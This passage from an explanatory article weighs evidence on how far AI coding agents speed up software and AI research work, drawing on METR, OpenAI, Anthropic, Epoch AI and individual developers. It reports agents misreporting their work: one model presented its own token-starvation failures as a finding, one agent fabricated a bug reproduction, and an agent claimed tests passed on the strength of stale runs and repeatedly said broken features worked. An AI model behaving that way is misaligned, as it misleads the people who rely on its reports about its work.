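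The other 19 pull requests wait in a queue, which grows to about 76 after four weeks. A new pull request then waits more than three weeks. The project changes in the meantime, so the waiting code is more likely to conflict with it. An engineer on this team could truthfully say that a feature now takes a day to write, but the customer who asked for it sees no difference.

Demirer and colleagues express the same idea with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. This is low, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for a person's time. If the two inputs count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

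output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where each quantity is a multiple of its level before AI. The equal weights are for illustration, and the researchers' model links several such stages together.

| Code | Human effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.39 |

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code adds little more, and even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. After a tenfold increase, 10% more human effort raises output more than any further increase in code. A team at that stage would gain more by giving people extra time for review than by running more agents.

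Review is only one source of delay. In a planning exercise in March 2026, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had three colleagues act out two working days with imaginary agents that had a 200-hour time horizon. The players guessed that they would get three to five times as much done, but they soon had to wait for feedback, experiments and data from human participants. Kwa then sketched a future research project that would take about 42 days, with agents working for eight hours of that time. Most of the rest was spent on things like waiting for access to an unreleased model and for its developer to read the findings. An agent that worked instantly would shorten this project by less than 1%. These figures are guesses from a planning exercise, but they show that faster coding saves little time once coding is a small part of the schedule.

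Some of the extra code also goes into work that would not have been worth doing before. METR distinguishes between how much AI speeds up the tasks people already did, how much it speeds up the tasks they do now, and how much more valuable their work becomes. Suppose a developer uses an agent to build a dashboard in an hour instead of the week it would have taken by hand. If the developer would never have spent a week on it, the company has gained only what the dashboard is worth.

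Jellyfish also suggests that teams may spend the time they save on testing and cleaning up old code, which improves the software without adding features. Or they may give AI mostly low-risk jobs, such as old bug reports, so the features that customers are waiting for take as long as before. In either case, a count of shipped features would understate the benefit. A count of releases would also miss the extra work that can come with AI. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes studies in which developers released more software but worked longer hours and fixed more problems after release.

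### What AI companies report about their own staff

Staff at the companies that build coding agents get new models early and can use them heavily, so their figures give some idea of what other teams might see later. However, the companies choose what to measure and publish.

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, twice the rate in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who hands over ten of the shorter tasks can expect to get about five back unfinished or wrong, and may have to check all ten to find out which.

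Success varied a lot with the type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, which also affects the trend in the overall rate. For example, if a team gave agents only these two jobs, increasing monitoring from 20% to 60% of the tasks would raise the overall rate from 36% to 57%, even if the agents got no better at either job. OpenAI's researchers may have learned what to delegate while the models were also improving, and the published rates don't separate the two effects.

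OpenAI's staff use agents much more than they used to. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 of computing a day on agents, and the top tenth used more than $7,000, according to Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). By October the median was $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices. Each researcher's agents then ran for an average total of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, and more than two-thirds of researchers typically had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of the day.

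Running time measures how much a company spends on agents, and eight hours of work that ends in a wrong answer adds as much to it as eight hours that ends in a correct one. Some evidence suggests that researchers do benefit from the agents. Several teams stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now handle those problems. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months with the best agents. But researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that people still set the research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

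Anthropic uses a different measure. It calculates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself supplies some of the ratings. The Rundown AI reports one example in which Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on tasks that researchers had already chosen to delegate, so the two percentages can't be compared.

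Most agent turns also ended much sooner than the famous long runs suggest. Around the time of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that 99.9% of turns in Claude Code lasted no longer than about 42 minutes, and that the median was far shorter. Turns ended when Claude stopped to ask for feedback or the user stepped in. The model's time horizon of about five hours measures how long tasks take people, so the two figures don't conflict. The 42 minutes describes how people used the agent and doesn't set a limit on what it could do.

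Anthropic's most striking figure is for code. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026) tried to work out what this meant for researchers' productivity, in an analysis that some colleagues at METR disagree with. The simplest version is

productivity gain = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time on it, eight times as much code gives a gain of 8^0.5, or 2.8 times. The formula assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be and that AI helps with nothing else.

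The first assumption is doubtful. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, and some of those lines presumably did the same job less concisely. Dividing by 1.83, a rough middle value, reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the gain to 2.1. Agents also produce code that people barely need. Kwa's colleagues used them to diagram every dependency between a project's tasks and to redo a whole statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa still thinks coding agents have more than doubled researchers' productivity at Anthropic, and considers 2.5 times a reasonable estimate.

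Speeding up researchers doesn't speed up model progress by the same amount, because progress also depends on computing power. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. It may have reached double by the autumn. A METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

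Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers. The assessment also has no comparison group, so METR had to judge what would have happened without AI. It measures scores on tasks with clear answers, which doesn't directly show whether an ordinary company ships better software.

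### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the tasks its employees do every week. One of its researchers first tried this in February 2026, and the AI failed every task. Epoch AI then built a larger set of tasks, including planning research projects, running pilot experiments and designing graphics. The models have to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch AI grades the results by the criteria it would apply to a person's work, and it would hand over a task only if a model met all of them.

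In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that every piece of work in the test would have been sent back for changes if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation. The models may also have met the easier criteria first. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

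In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have been misled. Fable 5.1's typical fault was easier to spot. Given many examples of Epoch AI's style, it designed a graph with too much information to read easily, while Epoch AI's own designer made a simple one.

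The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needs judgement, so the overall score probably understates how useful they are to programmers. Epoch AI also dropped a basic chart-making task, which is now partly automated, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Including that task, the clearest success, would raise the average.

Epoch AI reached the same verdict in November on Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two top-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Hong reports. Epoch AI both sets and grades the tasks, and another employer might accept work that Epoch would send back. But it has no product to sell in this test, and it was judging work it knows well.

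### Where two developers put the human

Dan Luu, the engineer whose agent fabricated a bug reproduction, is comfortable releasing code that no person has read. This confidence comes from Luu's first job, which was ten years at the processor design company Centaur (*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu, 2026). Centaur didn't review code by default and had almost no handwritten tests. It had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that ran tests around the clock. Around 80% of the machines generated new tests at random, and the rest reran old tests that had once found a bug. Fewer than one serious bug a year reached users.

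Luu thinks the same approach suits coding agents, because one person with agents can produce more code than ten people can read. Running a thousand different tests in a day is more likely to find a bug than running one test a thousand times. When Luu has a model write a program that generates random tests, the tests usually find real bugs within minutes, even in projects that their developers thought were well tested.

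The method still needs a person who knows about testing. As of June 2026, Luu found that models were bad at deciding how to vary the inputs and missed cases that a person in a hurry would include. Luu has tried having agents discuss and improve the process themselves, but hasn't got this to work without outside feedback from a person or real users. False alarms are also a problem, so Luu has several agents check each reported bug independently and asks for something a person can look at, such as a video.

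At work, Luu built a pipeline that takes a customer's complaint, finds the fault and proposes a fix, along with a test that should catch the bug if it comes back. Luu's employer keeps the more traditional rule that a person reviews every fix, and so far none has turned out to address a bug that didn't exist. The evidence for releasing code without review therefore comes mainly from Centaur, which spent slightly more than half its effort on testing. Few software companies test nearly that much, and one that dropped review without adding the tests would take a much bigger risk.

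In *Babysitting the Agent*, Christopher Meiklejohn (2026) describes building an app for live-music fans mostly with Claude and adding 52 guardrails in 14 days, each in response to a mistake the agent had just made. One guardrail blocked code uploads unless the browser tests had run since the last change, because the agent had claimed success based on an old run. Another rejected hard-coded colours, which broke the app's dark mode. A rule against editing branches that had already been merged had to be written four times.

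Each guardrail stopped the mistake it was written for, but the agent then made a different one. Meiklejohn recorded 22 incidents in the first week and 34 in the second. In about half of them each week (11 and 16), the agent said something worked and Meiklejohn found that it didn't. Most of the work used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, in April and early May 2026. The rise doesn't prove that the guardrails made things worse, because Meiklejohn doesn't say how much the agent built each week, and an annoyed person may record more incidents. But there is no sign that the guardrails reduced the checking a person had to do.

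A redesign of the app's festival pages shows why. The test suite reported 543 passes and no failures, and the screenshots looked fine. When Meiklejohn opened the released page, the picture at the top was a black rectangle and the cards below it did nothing when tapped. Fixing this took five more pull requests. Many of the guardrails checked that the agent had followed a procedure, such as running the tests or attaching a screenshot, which an agent can do and still deliver a page that doesn't work.

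Luu's kind of testing would probably have found the dead cards, since a program that taps things at random and expects something to happen would soon reach one. It might not have found the black rectangle unless somebody had thought to write a rule about how the picture should look. These are the arrangements that the two developers and two of the AI companies describe:

| Who | What agents do | What people do |
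|---|---|---|
| Luu's preferred method | Write code and run random tests on it | Direct the testing and look for gaps in it |
| Luu's pipeline at work | Turn complaints into proposed fixes and tests | Review every fix |
| Meiklejohn | Write features and pass the guardrails | Try out every feature by hand |
| Claude Code team | Write and review changes | Approve the changes that a classifier sends them, and all changes to critical code |
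| OpenAI's researchers | Write code, run experiments and monitor training | Choose the questions, judge the results and decide what to deploy |

The arrangements differ in how much human time each extra feature takes. If Meiklejohn's agent builds twice as many features, Meiklejohn has twice as many to click through. Luu's preferred method needs a lot of work at the start, but the same test generator can then check the next hundred changes with only occasional attention. It therefore better suits agents that write code all day, as long as the team can build the generator and the software has rules that a program can check. For a small app where most faults are visual, ten minutes of tapping through it may still find more.
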